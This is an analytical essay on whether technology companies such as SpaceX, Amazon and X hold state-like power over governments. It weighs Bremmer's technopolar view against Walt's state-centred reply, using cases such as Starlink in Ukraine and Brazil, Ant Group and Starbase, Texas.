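# Technology companies with state-like power and the risk of private government

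## What counts as state-like power, and what makes a government dependent

In mid-October 2026, Ukrainian military drones began to lose their data connection when they flew faster than 160 kilometres per hour, the Associated Press reported in *Presidential adviser says Ukraine is in talks to lift speed limit* (2026). The cause was a new limit on Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite service. Ukraine was at war and relied for part of its air defence on a service it did not own and could not quickly replace.

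A technology company has state-like power when it can do some of what states do: use or deny force, make and enforce rules, judge disputes, raise revenue and control territory. A few such companies now supply satellites, rocket launches, cloud computing (computing power rented in remote data centres) and artificial intelligence that governments rely on. Some investors are also building privately run cities. The worry in both cases is private governance, in which a private body makes and enforces rules for people who cannot easily refuse or leave. Its opposite is government by public institutions, meaning the courts, legislatures and agencies that answer to citizens by law.

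### Weber's definition and the five functions

The usual starting point is the German sociologist Max Weber's lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), which defines the state as the group of people who successfully claim a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" over a particular territory. This defines the state by the means it uses, since states have pursued all sorts of ends. An organisation therefore does not become a state by running schools or delivering post. The monopoly also allows for private force that the state permits, so security guards and arms manufacturers do not break it.

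A less famous part of the lecture bears more directly on technology companies. In Weber's account, rulers built the modern state by taking the means of administration, war and finance from people who had held them in their own right. Officials then worked with equipment that belonged to the state. A defence ministry that depends on private rockets and keeps its files in private data centres has returned some of that equipment to private hands. The parallel is imperfect, because the earlier holders had these means by right, while a launch company needs a licence that a regulator can refuse.

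Weber's definition covers only force and territory. States also make rules, judge disputes and raise revenue, and a company can perform one of these functions extensively and another not at all.

No technology company may lawfully use force on its own authority, but several supply things that armed forces need and can withhold them. SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium- and heavy-lift missions in the main US national security launch programme in 2025, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). The power to withhold may not belong to the supplier, however. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) cites sources who traced the decision in that case to the American government.

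SpaceX also has a town, Starbase, Texas, which grew up around the company's launch site and became a city in May 2025 after residents voted 212 to 6 to incorporate it. By September 2026 the city was looking for six officers and two sergeants for its own police department, as Putman (2026) reported in *Starbase, home to SpaceX, launches hiring for new police department*. The officers' powers will come from Texas law, so by Weber's definition they will be part of the state's monopoly on legitimate force, even if most residents work for SpaceX.

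Companies come closest to governing when they make rules. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that a provider's terms of service can determine what research a customer may do, how long the provider keeps data and when it may suspend an account. Large firms are subject to such rules too. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus for its 2026 share offering, lists as a risk that Apple or Google could remove its apps for breaking app-store guidelines. But legislatures can override any of these rules. The prospectus also covers European data protection law, Britain's Online Safety Act and Australia's minimum age for social media, with penalties ranging from fines to orders to change or stop a business practice.

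A company that writes rules for its users commonly also decides disputes over them, such as an appeal against a suspension. It cannot jail a user who loses, and even a private arbitrator's award needs a public court to enforce it if the losing side refuses to pay. Koithan (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Texas city Starbase staffing up to build its own government* that Starbase, a settlement of about 500 people who mostly work for SpaceX, has been seeking a part-time municipal judge, a clerk and a prosecutor. That would give a company town a working court, though Texas municipal courts handle minor offences and higher state courts can reverse their decisions.

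Technology companies cannot levy taxes, but they can bargain over the taxes they owe. They charge prices, which customers may decline to pay, although that choice means less when they have nowhere else to go. SpaceX wants a property tax break for a $24 billion gas-fired power plant and computing centre in Starbase, and the city commission will consider the request on 9 December 2026 under the Texas Tax Code. SpaceX cannot exempt itself, but two of the three commissioners are its employees, as Greenwood (2026) reported in *SpaceX seeks tax break from Texas city, led by SpaceX executives*.

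Similarly, a company that buys land gains a landlord's rights, but the state keeps its jurisdiction. Local boundaries are more negotiable. Garcia (2026) reported in *SpaceX to fund Brownsville water projects in exchange for land* that the city of Brownsville agreed to release roughly 445 acres from its limits at SpaceX's request, in exchange for up to $220 million in water and wastewater projects. The land is no longer part of Brownsville, but it remains under Texas's jurisdiction.

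### Size, influence, control and authority

Much of the confusion about these companies comes from treating four different things as one.

Market power is the ability to set prices and terms because customers have few alternatives. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 65 per cent of the world cloud market in 2024, according to Bosoer's *Between retreat and return*. Political influence is the ability to sway decisions that officials still make. Firms have long had such influence. Bosoer cites the scholar Susan Strange's observation that, by the early 1990s, firms kept de facto embassies in Brussels and Washington. Since then, governments have also sent diplomats to firms, and in 2017 Denmark appointed the first ambassador to the technology industry.

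Control of a service that a state needs is another kind of power. A firm with a small market share and no lobbyists can have it if it makes a component that nobody else makes. Final authority, or sovereignty, belongs to whoever can decide a matter with no higher power entitled to overrule the decision. When a company and a government give contrary orders and neither backs down, the one with final authority is the one whose order the courts, the police and the company's own engineers carry out. No technology company holds final authority over any territory today.

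Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for another. For instance, writers often compare a technology firm's stock-market value with a country's gross domestic product. Market value is the price of all the profits investors expect in future, while GDP is a single year's output, so the comparison does not even measure relative wealth, let alone relative authority. Bosoer's own, more careful conclusion is that the largest firms have structural power, meaning that they shape the conditions under which others must act, but that the state shows no clear sign of retreat.

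A contractor that serves a state also differs from a body that replaces it. SpaceX acted as a contractor when it carried all five American cargo and crew missions to the International Space Station in 2025, because a public agency chose the task, paid for it and remained answerable for it. A replacement makes its own rules and enforces them on people who have no official above it to complain to. Some chartered companies of earlier centuries, which taxed and fought under a grant from a crown, were replacements. Starbase fits neither description well, because it is legally a public body but its officers come largely from one private employer.

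Marciniak offers a framework for judging such mixed cases. Private power over people does most harm when four conditions coincide: the service matters for taking part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get those decisions effectively reviewed. The framework is drawn from a review of existing literature on rights in the European Union and is not a measured result. It usefully leaves out size, so a modest firm that met all four conditions would raise much more concern than a huge firm with many rivals and a working appeals process.

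### Dependence and leverage

A contractor can remain a contractor on paper while the government loses the staff and equipment to do without it. Dependence is the harm a party would suffer if a supplier withdrew, over the time needed to replace it. A simple sum makes the idea concrete. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration:

exposure = loss per month × months to replace

If a government would lose 10 units of value a month without its supplier, and needs 24 months to build or buy a substitute, its exposure is 240 units. A standby supplier that can take over in 3 months reduces that exposure to 30 units, even though the government relies on the service just as much from day to day. Because exposure depends on replacement time, the supplier's share of the government's current business is a poor guide to dependence.

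The calculation also shows roughly when a backup is worth paying for. Suppose the standby arrangement costs 1 unit a month and saves 210 units if the main supplier withdraws. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of withdrawal in any month is above 1 in 210, or about one withdrawal every seventeen and a half years. A finance ministry that has never seen a withdrawal may well think they are too rare to justify the expense.

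Real losses vary over time. If a substitute phases in steadily over the 24 months, the loss shrinks each month and the total halves to 120. War raises the total. For a government under attack, the first month can matter more than the other 23 combined, because an army that loses its communications for a week may lose ground or lives that no later replacement restores.

Dependence alone does not give a supplier leverage, which is the ability to change another party's conduct by credibly threatening to withdraw, exclude or punish. A government can be badly exposed to a supplier that has no leverage over it, for example when the danger is bankruptcy or a technical failure rather than a threat. A threat is credible only if the party making it could bear the consequences. The supplier's losses can be estimated in the same way as the government's, by counting the revenue it would forgo, the months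 it would need to find other customers, and the effects of any government retaliation. The two totals are not strictly comparable, since one may be in dollars and the other in casualties, but a threat that would ruin the company making it is unlikely to work.

### What companies need from governments

SpaceX and the US government depend on each other, and this is unusually well documented because US law requires a company to describe its risks before it sells shares to the public. US government agencies provided about one-fifth of SpaceX's $18.7 billion revenue in 2025, and its prospectus includes the customary warning that government customers may cancel or decline to renew contracts, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026). Those agencies could in time spend that money, a little under $4 billion a year, elsewhere.

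Licences matter at least as much as contracts. *SpaceX's IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company's Financials* (Via Satellite, 2026) highlights, among other risks, delays at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the use of radio frequencies, and at the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses launches. SpaceX acknowledges that, after repeated accidents, regulators could delay or deny the approvals it needs to fly. It also needed the FCC's approval to buy radio spectrum from EchoStar, another satellite company, and received it in May 2026.

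The company also has physical needs. SpaceX says that power and water increasingly constrain its data centres, that it relies heavily on natural gas to run them, and that it buys its AI processors order by order, with no long-term contract with the suppliers. Governments decide on power plants, water rights and chip exports, even though they do not own most of these inputs. The company's dependence on courts is easier to overlook. Its title to its land, its claims against customers who do not pay, and the share structure that gives its founder, Elon Musk, a majority of the votes all depend on enforcement by public courts.

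Companies put nearly everything into their lists of risk factors to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a list shows that these dependencies exist but gives little indication of how large they are. A company also doesn't depend on every government in this way. The US government can ground SpaceX's rockets, but Ukraine's government can't, and if it withdrew permission for Starlink to operate in Ukraine, it would mainly hurt its own army. The same company may therefore be a supplier that depends on one government and a nearly indispensable patron of another.

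### From dependence to lasting power

Software buyers use "lock-in" for the cost of changing suppliers, but in debates about AI and political power it means a state of affairs that becomes extremely hard to reverse for a very long time. Twenty-four months without a substitute is a serious problem, but lock-in in this sense would require that no replacement be in sight, perhaps because those in power can stop anyone from building one. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a large part of humanity or its long-term future. Lock-in and catastrophe can each occur without the other. A war could kill hundreds of millions and leave the survivors free to rebuild their institutions, and a small ruling group could in principle entrench itself for centuries while treating people tolerably. Some researchers worry that both could result from power concentration, in which a small group gains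 control over decisions that many people or institutions used to share.

There are four competing views of where this leads. The political scientist Ian Bremmer describes a "technopolar" order, in which technology companies already have power comparable to that of states. Others argue that states remain in control, because companies operate on their territory and under laws that governments can change and enforce. Advocates of charter cities, which a host state allows to have their own laws and administration and which are sometimes run by a company, argue that private government can be better government because it must attract residents who are free to go elsewhere. The most pessimistic view is that whoever controls the systems of frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable models, might seize power or make their hold on it permanent, because machines could do the work of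 the obedient staff that Weber thought every ruler needs.

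## The view that technology companies now rival states

Ian Bremmer, who founded the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, gave this view its name in "The Technopolar Moment", a 2021 essay in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. His leading example was the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January that year. Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump's accounts, PayPal, Stripe and Shopify also cut him off, and Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network that rioters had used to organise. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, his summary of the essay, Bremmer writes that the companies acted on their own initiative while Congress and the courts were powerless to respond.

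The bans showed that these companies had power over who could speak and do business online. They are weaker evidence of power over the state. Trump remained president until his term ended. When he returned to office in 2025, the heads of Meta, Amazon and Google were "front and centre" at the inauguration, according to *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays by international-relations scholars.

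### The argument step by step

Bremmer thinks today's technology companies have two advantages that earlier corporate giants lacked: they created digital space, and they supply much of what a modern society needs to run. Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People conduct a growing share of their civic, economic and private lives in digital space.
2. A few companies built that space and have more say over its rules than any government.
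3. The same companies supply things that governments need in order to function, including cloud computing, payment systems and cybersecurity.
4. Anyone who governs that much of people's lives, and on whom governments also depend, has power of a kind that used to belong to states.
5. The largest technology companies are therefore geopolitical powers in their own right.

To show that governments need these companies, Bremmer cites a Russian hacking campaign against US agencies, which he says Microsoft discovered and cut off before the National Security Agency did. (The security firm FireEye actually raised the alarm first, in December 2020, but it was a private company too, so the correction does his argument no harm.)

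The argument depends most on the inference that companies running online life hold state-like power, and this inference is also the easiest to doubt. A company could govern much of what people do online and still have to stop when a government told it to. Bremmer concedes much of this. The servers, money and staff behind digital space are all in some state's territory and subject to its laws, and he calls the companies' takeover of state functions partly a policy choice. In a passage quoted in The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?*, he credits the companies with "a form of sovereignty", but he adds that they face constraints and answer to shareholders, employees, users and advertisers. He also does not expect anyone to carry a Google passport. In an interview for Marketplace's *Forget the U.S. and China — Big Tech is the next world power* (2023), he said he was concerned about the algorithms,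 controlled by a few companies "in sovereign fashion", that shape how people vote, spend and make friends.

Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023) describes Amazon, Apple, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent as having effectively become "independent, sovereign actors" in the digital realms they control. It suggests that competition between states and companies may matter as much to the balance of power as competition between the United States and China. Alibaba's inclusion is odd, because China's government had already cracked down on the company. Csernatoni (2025), in *Corporate Geopolitics*, reads the crackdown as a signal that no company can rival the Communist Party's authority.

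Bremmer's contrast with the past is also weak. He says that even the East India Company operated through governments, which remained at least nominally in charge. But as Singh and Reuel (2025) point out in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, that company had a private army and collected taxes. No technology company has an army. Technology companies are new in how many people they reach and how much of daily life they touch.

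### Why platforms came to govern

The sociologist Vili Lehdonvirta's book *Cloud Empires* (2022) offers an explanation of why companies that set out to sell software or books ended up governing people, which Bremmer says less about. Strangers trading with each other need some assurance that they won't be cheated. In the small online communities of the 1990s, people knew one another and informal rules were enough. Those rules broke down as the communities grew, and the founders who kept large markets going did so by writing official rules and enforcing them. *The Great Betrayal* (Lehdonvirta, 2023), an essay drawn from the book, counts Ross Ulbricht among these founders. Ulbricht, the libertarian who founded the drug marketplace Silk Road, found that he could not sustain a sizeable market without coercion. Companies could therefore end up governing even if their leaders had not wanted to.

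Lehdonvirta also points out that platforms differ from states because their rules apply to everyone who has signed up, wherever they live, rather than to everyone in a certain area. By eBay's own figures, more than 90 per cent of its sellers export, and Lehdonvirta's research group found that more than 90 per cent of contracts on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, cross a border. Some of these markets did not exist until the platforms built them, which complicates the idea that platforms have simply taken territory from states. Lehdonvirta compares the politics of platforms to those of Stuart England, which had laws and courts but where the monarch could override them, raise levies and seize a successful business.

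The legal scholar Frank Pasquale makes a narrower claim. In a 2017 essay about Amazon, he proposed the term "functional sovereignty" for a company's control over a particular function, such as settling disputes between buyers and sellers or, in Airbnb's case, regulating room rentals in a city. A state can lose one function after another this way without losing territory. Pasquale's claim is easier to test than Bremmer's because it does not treat digital space as a separate realm, and one can check whose decision usually stands for each function.

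Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, puts more of the blame on governments. In *The Tech Coup* (2024), she argues that democracies let companies take over public tasks by regulating too little and outsourcing too much. She worries most about accountability, since voters cannot remove the executives who now make the decisions.

Rebecca Adler-Nissen and Tobias Liebetrau (2026) make the most ambitious claim, that technology companies are "world makers". They mean that the companies are "actively reshaping the basic categories through which international politics is understood and practiced" (quoted in Bosoer). Sovereignty may be one of those categories. In *Sovereignty-as-a-service*, Grohmann and Costa Barbosa (2026) analysed official material that Microsoft, Amazon and Google released in 2022 and 2023, when European regulators were pressing them over control of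 data. The companies responded with branded cloud products that presented sovereignty as a technical, legal and infrastructural matter. A minister who accepts that framing might stop asking whether the government should depend on the supplier at all. The study examined what the companies published, so it is evidence that they tried to redefine sovereignty, but it does not measure how many ministers they persuaded.

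These writers disagree most about what should happen next. Eurasia Group thinks that effective AI regulation will require giving major technology firms a formal role in making the rules. Schaake would see that as adding to the problem. Lehdonvirta doubts that any one government can legitimately represent users who mostly live elsewhere, and he would rather users gained political rights within the platforms. Bremmer's view has shifted since 2021. In GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he worries more about companies and the state merging than about one replacing the other.

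### How a service becomes authority

Offering a useful service does not by itself give a company authority over anyone. That authority develops later, and the process is easiest to see in the case of a small business on an online marketplace. The figures below are invented.

Suppose a lamp maker earns $50,000 a year in profit and starts listing its lamps on a large marketplace. At first the marketplace brings in a tenth of the profit, or $5,000. If the marketplace closed the account, the lamp maker could recover about half of that through its own website, so it would lose about $2,500 a year.

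The lamps sell well, and after a few years the marketplace accounts for four-fifths of the profit, or $40,000. The lamp maker has let its website lapse and has not replaced the employee who ran it. If it had to leave the marketplace now, it could recover only a quarter of that profit elsewhere.

cost of leaving = profit earned through the platform × share that cannot be won back

Leaving would now cost the lamp maker $30,000 a year, twelve times as much as before. Growth in sales alone would have raised the cost eightfold. The rest of the increase comes from the loss of the website and the employee, which raised the share that the lamp maker could not win back from a half to three-quarters.

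The same sum limits what the marketplace can demand. The lamp maker will accept a higher commission, or a rule against offering lower prices elsewhere, as long as the change costs it less than $30,000 a year. These rules are formally terms of service, which the lamp maker accepted by ticking a box, but they work much like law. The marketplace writes them alone, applies them to every seller, decides who has broken them and punishes offenders by suspending their accounts. For the lamp maker, a suspension amounts to a fine of $30,000 a year, which the marketplace can impose without police.

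Lehdonvirta's account of Amazon follows this course. Once the company was dominant, he writes, it charged merchants increasing levies, bent the rules to favour insiders and took over successful listings for its own retail business. Two of its business partners told him that it had gone from egalitarian to "really predatory toward successful third-party sellers". The accounts of two disappointed partners are limited evidence, but the pattern is consistent with the calculation.

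Parler was hit harder because it lost its place in both major app stores and its Amazon hosting at about the same time. A business that loses one supplier can usually turn to another, but if all the main suppliers refuse it at once, it can recover almost none of what it lost, even if none of them has a monopoly.

Governments can become dependent on technology companies. *Infrastructural Capture* (2025), an analysis by the Austrian research institute oiip, describes a self-reinforcing "privatization-dependency loop" in the US federal government, where technology companies now provide much of the digital infrastructure the state runs on. A ministry that outsources its computing tends to lose the staff who understood it, so it needs the contractor for the next project too.

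A company that supplies and runs a computer system has a kind of influence that lobbying does not give, because it can switch the system off without having to persuade an official. Alina Utrata makes this argument in the collection by Atal and colleagues, using Starlink in Ukraine as her example.

Unlike the lamp maker, a government can change the law, but this helps less when the supplier is foreign. Indonesia, which has moved its entire immigration service to Amazon's cloud, has far less power over Amazon than the United States does.

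### Whether a court's power to overrule settles the matter

One objection is that a company that sets rules for its customers is not sovereign if a court can overrule it. Airlines and golf clubs also write rules and expel people who break them, but people don't consider them states. The legal scholars David Johnson and David Post argued in an early article on law and the internet that making law requires some means of enforcing it, and that enforcement depends largely on physical control over people and things. A judge can order the marketplace to restore the lamp maker's account and seize the company's money if it refuses, but the marketplace has no comparable power over the judge.

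People who hold the technopolar view can reply that courts are slow. If its lawsuit takes two years, the lamp maker will have lost $60,000 before the judgment, more than it used to earn in a year, and will still have to pay its lawyers. Most sellers in that position would give in or go out of business. The company's decision then stands because nobody can afford to challenge it, and the seller would find that hard to tell from having no right to challenge it. According to Lehdonvirta, e-commerce platforms now resolve more disputes than all the world's court systems.

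Courts can also act only where they have jurisdiction, and here physical control favours the companies. In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and the company refused to hand them over. A federal appeals court sided with Microsoft, ruling that the relevant statute did not apply abroad, and the case reached the Supreme Court in February 2018, as Woods recounts in the *Yale Law Journal*. By then Microsoft had withheld the emails from the American government for more than four years.

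Microsoft's victory is less impressive on a closer look. The company argued that the warrant would intrude on Irish sovereignty, so it was relying on another state's authority and claimed none of its own. In March 2018, within weeks of the hearing, Congress ended the dispute by passing a law that extended such warrants to data held abroad.

Legislatures are not always willing to rein in technology companies. The companies have become central to governments' pursuit of economic growth and security, and Bradford (2026), in *How technology is reshaping the world order*, thinks this explains the hesitation. The companies can also threaten to leave. Sarah Logan, a contributor to the collection by Atal and colleagues, cites the dispute over Australia's media law, in which the threat mattered because a departure would have changed how Australians communicate. Broeders, Sukumar and colleagues (2025),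 in *Digital corporate autonomy*, also reject the common assumption in their field that companies simply comply with government policy.

The reply shows that companies govern, since their decisions are often final in practice for a small seller or for a government with little hold over a foreign supplier. It does not show that companies are sovereign, which Eurasia Group's stronger claim requires. A company would show sovereignty if it successfully defied a final order from the government of the country where its staff and servers are. The bans of January 2021 did not meet this test, because no government had ordered the companies to keep serving Trump or Parler.

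## The view that states remain in command

Stephen Walt, who teaches international relations at Harvard, replied to Bremmer in *Foreign Policy* in November 2021. He wrote that anyone betting on whether states or technology companies will shape the future should bet on states. Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won’t Remake the Global Order* (2021) includes a long extract giving his reasons. The number of independent states has grown steadily since 1945 because national groups keep wanting states of their own. In an emergency, people turn to their government, not to the head of Apple. States also decide when and whom to fight, and citizens in nearly every country willingly go to war when their state decides to.

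Walt's best point is that technology companies take for granted privileges that governments gave them. These include limited liability and legal personhood, and in the United States a statute known as Section 230 protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Governments can also restrict a company's supplies. The Chinese manufacturer Huawei suddenly could not buy the chips it needed because a government had blocked the sales. On this view, technology companies may prosper, but on terms that governments can change. Governments can even break up technology companies, as The Week pointed out in its own reply to Bremmer, and companies have no comparable power over governments.

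A government with power over a company may still depend on it too heavily to use that power. Walt's argument is about who would probably win an all-out fight, but most disputes end long before that, and the side with less to lose may get its way.

### The Columbia study

Eight students at Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA) wrote *The Technopolar World* (Aiken, Allen and colleagues, 2025) for Eurasia Group, Bremmer's own consultancy, and agreed with Walt. They first collected cases from news reports and academic work and sorted them by how much choice the company had. Sometimes a company is an object that states fight over, as TikTok was when Washington tried to force its Chinese owner to sell. Sometimes it is an arena that others use, as Facebook was when Russian operatives reached an estimated 126 million of its users around the 2016 American election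 in pursuit of Russia's aims. The students call a company an actor only if it deliberately pursues its own aim in international affairs.

They found few clear examples. The main ones are Starlink's service to Ukraine and its activation in Iran in September 2022, when the government was cutting off the internet during mass protests and activists smuggled in terminals. Even the Iranian example is mixed. Musk announced the service on the day the Biden administration lifted sanctions to allow it, so SpaceX had US permission to defy the Iranian government.

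The students then scored nine companies on their potential to act geopolitically, on a scale from 1 to 8. A company earned points for having the most advanced technology of its type, light regulation at home and digital investments abroad, and up to two points for private ownership. It also earned points for having no national-security role, no government contracts and no legal disputes with foreign governments. SpaceX, X and Facebook scored highest, with 5 points each, while the Chinese equipment maker ZTE and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC scored lowest, with 2 each.

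The index is flawed, as the students admit. All nine companies scored zero on legal disputes, so that item does not distinguish between them. Microsoft got a point for having no national-security role, although the students' own table describes it as an important cybersecurity partner of the US government. More seriously, the students treat government contracts purely as a restraint on the company, although SpaceX's contracts have also made the government dependent on it.

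The study ends by predicting that a company's freedom to act abroad grows as its technology spreads, levels off once governments take notice, and then shrinks as they regulate and sue. It expects Chinese companies to reach their limit sooner. In the long run, the students expect companies to cede their geopolitical agency to states, which makes a technopolar world unlikely. They give no dates, so it is hard to say what would prove them wrong. A company still defying governments in 2040 might just be at an early stage. Their more modest claim, that companies can act on the world stage "until governments decide otherwise", can be checked against cases in which a government did decide otherwise.

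### Ant Group gives way

On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba and its financial affiliate Ant Group, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ant was about to sell $35 billion of shares in what would have been the largest public offering in history. On 2 November the central bank and three other regulators summoned Ma and warned that Ant would face the same limits on capital and borrowing as a bank (Fortune, 2020). On 3 November, two days before the listing was due, the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended it. The exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) stated that Ant might no longer meet the conditions for listing after a "change in the regulatory environment".

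Ant made no public threat in return. The central bank ordered Ant to put its financial businesses into a holding company and to open its payments app to competitors. In January 2023 Ma gave up control, keeping about 6.2 per cent of the votes, and in July regulators ended the case with a fine of 7.12 billion yuan ($984 million). The fine was less than Ant had earned in a single quarter, but the loss in market value was much larger. Chen and Liu (2023) report in *Ant Group gets ‘very manageable’ $984 million fine* that Alibaba had lost more than $600 billion since the affair began, and that Ant was worth a fraction of its earlier $280 billion.

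Victory hurt the Chinese government too. Some investors had started to call the country's internet companies uninvestable, and officials persuaded Ma to come home from a long stay abroad to show that they supported private business. But officials kept the powers they had used. In September 2026 regulators were investigating units of Alibaba and the delivery company Meituan, and had recently fined the travel site Trip.com 5.2 billion yuan, according to China Money Network's *China Launches Antitrust Probe on Alibaba and Meituan Units* (2026).

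This is strong evidence about China. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a company resists, because Ant didn't try.

### X and Starlink in Brazil

In 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, ordered X to block accounts, mostly those of far-right activists whom the authorities accused of undermining democracy. X refused and withdrew its legal representatives from the country. The company alleged that Moraes wanted a representative in Brazil so that the police would have somebody to arrest. In late August he gave X 24 hours to name a representative. When it did not, he ordered internet providers to block the site.

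Moraes also needed a way to collect X's fines, which already exceeded $3 million. He froze Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts, reasoning that X and Starlink belonged to one economic group under Musk. Some legal experts doubted this, since the two companies have different shareholders. Starlink then told the telecommunications regulator, Anatel, that it would keep providing access to X until Moraes unfroze its accounts.

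That threat lasted a few days. On 2 September a panel of the court unanimously upheld the ban on X, and on 3 September Starlink said it would comply. A board member of Anatel told the Associated Press that the agency could eventually have seized equipment at Starlink's 23 ground stations in Brazil, according to ABC News' *Musk's Starlink backtracks and will comply with judge's order to block X*. JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024) reports that on 11 September Moraes ordered the transfer of 18.35 million reais from the frozen accounts to the treasury. X gave in on 21 September, when it named a representative and suspended accounts as ordered, according to Brasil de Fato. Moraes did not lift the ban until 8 October, partly because X had paid its fines into the wrong bank account.

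X and Starlink lost on every point in dispute. But the court had to pressure Brazilians as well as Musk. Fortune (2024) reported that anyone who reached X through a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location, risked a fine of 50,000 reais ($8,900) a day. The ban blocked a site with about 22 million Brazilian users, according to a figure given at a hearing of the Senado Federal (2024).

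### The Trump–Musk quarrel

Musk spent the first months of 2025 running the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office in Donald Trump's administration. He left at the end of May and attacked the president's budget bill as a "disgusting abomination". On 5 June Trump wrote that the easiest way to save billions would be to end Musk's government subsidies and contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would immediately begin decommissioning Dragon, the only American spacecraft then taking astronauts to the International Space Station.

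Musk took the threat back within hours, and the following week he said he regretted some of his posts. GIS Reports' *States vs. silicon* draws the lesson that "a partnership with power hinges on obedience". Musk did back down first, but Trump did not carry out his threat either. In July, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that the government could not do without most of them. Musk was not especially obedient afterwards, either. In early July he announced a new political party, although little came of it.

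Of the three governments, Washington depended most on the company it was threatening, and it alone did not follow through. The episode is limited evidence, since it was an argument between two impulsive men on social media and Trump never issued a formal order that SpaceX could have obeyed or defied. Still, the outcome is what one would expect if dependence limits what even a very powerful state can do.

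### Small states

Brazil was in a much stronger position than Washington. Carvalho (2024), in *Elon Musk backs down in fight with Brazil*, reports that Starlink had about 225,000 broadband contracts in the country, or 0.5 per cent of the market, making it the sixteenth-largest provider. Its departure would have hurt remote areas with no alternative but would have had little effect on most of the country. X, meanwhile, was losing one of its biggest markets outside the United States.

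Few countries have both advantages. A country with a hundredth of Brazil's users could make the same threat, but X would lose only a hundredth as much by leaving and might well decide that a local lawyer and compliance team were not worth the money. The country might also have no company bank accounts to freeze or ground stations to raid.

A weak government can usually still block a website, as Pakistan did with X during an election, but blocking removes the service without making the company do what the government wants. Blocking also works less well against satellites, as Iran discovered. Aiken and colleagues accept that a country's wealth and population affect its power over companies, but they treated foreign governments as a single group when they compared the nine firms. We can therefore learn little about countries like Paraguay or Malawi from their prediction that "states" will prevail.

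A small state may also have to reckon with the company's home government, as even Brazil did. In July 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Moraes, accusing him of censorship and of politicised prosecutions, including that of the former president Jair Bolsonaro. It lifted them that December. To Brazil, the state in command must have seemed to be the United States.

### If companies and governments merge

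Bremmer now accepts much of this view. In *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025), his sequel in *Foreign Affairs*, he writes that since the crackdown on Ma, even China's largest technology companies "serve at the pleasure of President Xi Jinping". He thinks the United States has moved in the opposite direction, with technology leaders taking control of the government.

Bremmer's explanation is that the early internet companies could grow with little help from the state, but companies building rockets, AI and quantum computers need public contracts, permits or subsidies. They therefore had to be on good terms with Washington, and controlling it became very valuable. Musk spent nearly $300 million on helping to elect Trump and a Republican Congress in 2024. He then got a position that Bremmer says he used to purge tens of thousands of civil servants and gain access to confidential data on millions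 of Americans, while still running his companies. Bremmer cites a Senate report that put Musk's financial gain from the arrangement at $2.37 billion, excluding any new contracts. Because the cuts left agencies less able to do their own work, Bremmer expects them to need private technology firms even more.

The essay came out on 13 May 2025, about three weeks before the quarrel. Bremmer had warned that the partnership might fray, so the quarrel does not refute him. But it does count against the word "capture", because someone who had captured the government would have been harder to push out.

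The state and technology companies can also merge with the president in control rather than the companies, and this seems at least as dangerous. In a comment on Walt's article, Alex Pentland of MIT called the choice between states and technology a false dichotomy and said that China "could not govern so completely" without its technological strength. The White House's order to limit Starshield in Ukraine is a recent American example of a government acting through a company's service.

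Companies can free a government from its checks because those checks depend partly on people. A president who wants to do something unlawful normally needs the help of many officials, who can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. Bremmer mentions tax officials who resigned over plans to search tax data for immigrants. If a contractor can run the search with software and a few engineers, such resignations won't slow it. Courts and legislatures may also find a contractor's work harder to inspect than an agency's. Aiken and colleagues say the secrecy of dealings between companies and governments limited their research, and it would limit a congressional committee's work too.

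Bremmer's evidence is mostly from a few months of one unusual administration, and some of it is whistleblowers' allegations. But if he is even partly right, some obvious remedies could backfire. People who fear that companies are becoming too strong for governments will want to give governments more power over them, through tougher licensing, conditions on contracts or even nationalisation. In a merged system, the president would hold those powers as well. Trump has already made federal contracts conditional on companies ending diversity programmes, as GIS Reports notes, and many firms quickly complied. A president could use the same pressure to obtain customers' data or have a critic's account closed.

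In this case, it makes more sense to restrain officials and executives together. A government could bar people from regulating companies they have a stake in, keep tax, health and immigration records in separate systems, and let courts examine what a contractor's software does. It might also have to protect a supplier's right to refuse government demands. Someone worried about corporate power could see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the military uses of its AI models as a company overruling an elected government, but someone worried about a merger of state and corporate power could see a contractor that is still able to refuse as doing part of the job of the officials who resigned.

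## The view that private government can be better government

Tax officials who resign and contractors who turn down orders restrain a ruler from inside. Advocates of private government rely instead on residents being able to leave. They argue that if people could choose a government as they choose a bank, a bad one would lose its customers, and it would matter much less whether voters or shareholders were in charge. The idea grew out of a paper about American suburbs.

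### Choosing a town

Economists in the 1950s were puzzled by how a government could learn what its citizens would pay for public goods, which are things that people enjoy in common, such as flood defences. Anyone who admits to valuing these goods may get a bigger tax bill, so everyone has a reason to understate what they want. Charles Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, pointed out that people reveal what they want when they move house, much as they do when they shop. A family that picks a suburb with good schools and high taxes has shown that it wants the schools enough to pay for them.

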